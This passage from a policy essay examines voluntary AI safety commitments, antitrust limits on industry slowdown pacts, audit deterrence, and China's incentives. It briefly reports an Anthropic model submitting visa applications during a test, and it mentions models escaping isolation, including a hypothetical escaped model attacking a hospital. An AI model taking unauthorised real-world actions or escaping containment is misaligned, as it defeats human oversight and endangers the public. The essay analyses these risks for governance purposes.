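Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of a government that buys its products. American consumer law also forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission could in principle act against a company that lied about keeping its promises, though it would struggle to prove that the company had broken promises this general.

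The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But Trump still opposes federal legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

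The administration has since put some pressure on the companies. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

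The companies therefore accepted more specific terms in December than they had in September. These terms are still voluntary. The first deadlines fall at the end of the month, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will comply. Outsiders can check whether each company has named an auditor, but they will learn much less about the auditor's access unless the company publishes the terms of that access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for some of their evaluators.

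An earlier arrangement was harder to check. On 4 August the White House and leading companies reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, but the White House did not publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping to a framework they haven't read, and smaller developers can't prepare to meet it.

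### Talks on a standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Under the accord, the six signatories will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Rivals are evidently willing to discuss common terms without being legally required to. But the three companies in the earlier talks are the leaders, so their willingness is weak evidence that a developer further behind would accept the standards they write.

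American law generally lets competitors write technical standards together, but not when they use the process to shut out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting. The recruits helped narrowly defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit in the association's electrical code. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the steel companies' actions.

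The steel companies said that plastic pipe might give off toxic fumes in a fire. A safety argument can be sincere and still benefit the companies that make it, and Gomez suspects this is true of the leading AI developers' arguments. An AI standards body would be easier to defend if it admitted smaller developers, published its reasons and let independent experts outvote the companies.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

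A limit on the pace of development carries more legal risk than a testing standard. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. If Northern and Southern agreed to delay their next models by three months, their customers would wait longer for better products and neither company would lose business to the other. A court could see that as a cartel restricting output, even if both companies were worried about an accident.

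Good intentions may not protect such a pact from antitrust law. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the law assumes competition is good for the public and that arguments to the contrary should be made to Congress. The government has also sued companies over a joint delay in technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled that year.

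Sharing plans can be risky even if neither company promises to slow down. If Southern tells Northern that its next model will not be ready until June, Northern can postpone its own launch or keep its prices high until then. Describing how a model escaped its isolation is much safer, because it helps both companies prevent accidents without revealing either one's launch date.

Companies have some lawful ways around the problem. They may jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, because American law protects joint petitions to the government. Each may also slow down and announce it, as long as they haven't agreed to do so together. But it can be hard to show in court whether the companies acted independently when one chief executive makes a commitment and another matches it within hours, as Altman did with embedded evaluators.

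In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI safety from antitrust law. An exemption limited to sharing test results and incident reports would protect exchanges that already carry fairly little antitrust risk, but not an agreement on the pace of AI development. If the exemption were broad enough to cover such an agreement, it might also protect companies that used safety as a pretext to delay products or exclude rivals.

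A government can reduce the second danger by supervising each agreement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a legal defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate on national defence or emergency needs, provided that officials sponsor and monitor the agreement. The federal government used this power in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI would let officials withdraw the protection if companies began to discuss prices.

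Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is right for steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, isolating its models or delaying a launch. Acting alone does not solve the problem of a common limit, under which each company slows down only because the others have promised to do the same.

### Promises made in Seoul and Washington

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and more joined later. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI still cites such commitments as building blocks for a national framework. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was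 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

Like the Future of Life Institute's grades, these figures measure disclosure better than security, but they show how little the public can confirm from a developer's signature.

Companies made more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including developers from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

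Most of the leading developers published something by the deadline. xAI published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. Two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence in June 2026, more than two years after they signed.

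Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, and the companies with the most reputation at stake mostly complied. It was harder to check whether a company had kept its promise to stop, because an outsider would need to know what its internal tests had found, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether it had carried on anyway. Each company also chose the level of risk at which it would have to stop, and could change that level later.

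Even a simple promise to report can lead to a dispute over what its words mean. The Seoul signatories also promised to publish information about their models' capabilities and limitations. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, several weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company had treated the first version as experimental. A regulator could have prevented that argument by defining what counts as a release.

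### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised more than most developers when it committed, in its 2023 safety framework, to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

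Anthropic publishes each version of its framework, so outsiders could see that it had dropped the promise. But they couldn't tell whether the old version would have forced the company to stop in 2026, because that depended on internal tests and on judgements about its safeguards. The decision is poor evidence that Anthropic stopped caring about safety, since nine months later it postponed a training run to improve its security, though no rule required the delay.

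Anthropic's promise to pause is better evidence of whether commitments last. Anthropic made it in 2023, when a pause seemed distant, and withdrew it as its models became more capable and competition intensified, which is when the public would most need it. A company at an earlier stage, such as Southern, may make ambitious promises, as Anthropic did, because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

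### Clauses that depend on a rival

Some frameworks state in advance when a company may relax its rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has actually changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to make sure it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a similar clause. Meta's framework, from early 2025, had much the same effect because it classed a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so one that merely matched a rival's dangerous ability might not qualify.

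These clauses have a reasonable motive. If Southern has already released a model that helps people make a pathogen, Northern prevents less harm by withholding its own. If strict rules put Northern out of business, the remaining developers might be less careful.

But they tie every company's safeguards to those of the least careful one. Suppose that each of Northern's four rivals has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a risky model in a given year. Even if Northern never does so first, the chance that at least one rival gives it grounds to relax is

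1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 per cent

OpenAI's clause requires an actual release and a public acknowledgement, both of which outsiders can check. They would find it harder to check OpenAI's view that the rival's safeguards were weaker or that the overall risk had barely changed.

A treaty can contain such a clause without collapsing if someone independent decides when it applies. A regulator that had tested Southern's model could let Northern relax one safeguard for a fixed period and penalise Southern to give it a reason to withdraw the model.

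### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI says that its September delay of Astra, to strengthen safeguards, hurt it competitively. No agreement required the delay, but by its own account OpenAI was keeping a promise in its own framework to match its safeguards to the danger of its models.

Customers could see when Astra became available, but not when it would have launched otherwise, whether OpenAI would have needed the extra time for ordinary engineering anyway, or how much business the company lost. A delayed launch also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research. If the model is good at research, the company might gain on its rivals even if it loses some sales.

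Still, the delay is some evidence that restraint is possible despite competition. OpenAI gave up something it wanted while Google was about to launch Gemini 4 Argon. But delaying a launch is a modest sacrifice for a company near the front, and we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would stop training for a year, which a strict agreement might require.

### When keeping the bargain pays

A company can keep an agreement out of self-interest if it expects others to retaliate when it cheats. Suppose Northern and Southern agree to limit their research. By secretly exceeding the limit, Northern gains $200 million a month. Once Southern finds out, it leaves the agreement, and Northern loses future benefits worth $1 billion. Northern gains from cheating only if it can hide this for more than

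$1,000 million ÷ $200 million = 5 months

An audit that exposes cheating within two months would therefore deter Northern from breaking the agreement, while an annual one might not. Southern only needs a prompt and credible report on whether Northern is complying, from someone who has seen Northern's research.

The calculation no longer holds if five months of cheating could decide the race, because Southern's retaliation would then come too late. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while a lead can still be reversed, so companies that believe AI will soon automate AI research have reason to settle the terms early.

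The record so far covers promises that required little sacrifice or that one company made alone. No frontier developer has yet signed a binding limit on its research, so nobody knows how developers would behave under one. The strongest evidence is that they often publish documents they have promised and tend to loosen promises that would stop them from proceeding. A statute could hold domestic companies to an agreement they wanted to leave, but it could not bind Chinese developers.

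### What a Chinese developer would gain from a limit

Chinese developers trail the American leaders on most measures, and a cap at the leaders' present level would let them catch up while the leaders waited. They would value this less if they expected to catch up anyway.

Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind and, because it can't buy enough advanced chips, falls another four months behind each year. Without an agreement, it would be 20 months behind in three years, but a three-year ceiling would let it catch up. If it were gaining four months a year, it would catch up in two years without any agreement, so it would have less reason to accept limits and inspectors.

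A ceiling also offers the Chinese government protection against accidents at American companies. An internal model that escapes in California could attack a hospital in Shanghai, and China has no say in how OpenAI isolates its models.

The form of the limit matters as much as whether there is one, because a freeze or a percentage cap would not help Chinese developers catch up in the same way. Amodei pairs pacing with tighter export controls, which Chinese officials can easily read as a proposal for China to accept second place. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic".

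### Why China might refuse or cheat

China has rejected an arms limit before, when it was behind its rivals. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests. China, which had no bomb, refused to join and tested its first one the next year. It signed a comprehensive test ban only in 1996, two months after its last test. A Chinese leader who considers AI as important as nuclear weapons might refuse any limit until Chinese developers have reached the frontier.

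Signing would not guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspections to expose this. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if a government could run a large model in a data centre it had not declared. American companies could cheat the same way, so China would have as much reason as the United States to demand inspections.

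The Chinese government has the means to enforce a limit at home. Since 2023 it has required developers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules concern services offered to the public, so they are not evidence that officials track internal models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. Their publications since then give little assurance, because none of those three had a full safety framework by June 2026.

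China officially favours international rules on AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Neither the initiative nor the proposal commits China to slow down, but a ceiling that applied equally to everyone would fit these principles better than a freeze.

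The United States is also an obstacle. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety days after hosting Xi, although the two governments had made progress at their summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). American developers can't negotiate a treaty for their government, and any private pact with Chinese companies would raise the same antitrust problem as a pact among themselves.

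The two countries agreed on something narrower in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to reveal how advanced its AI was or give up a capability that it wanted. An agreement not to help anyone build biological weapons, the lowest rung on Amodei's ladder, would have the same two advantages, while a limit on research would have neither.
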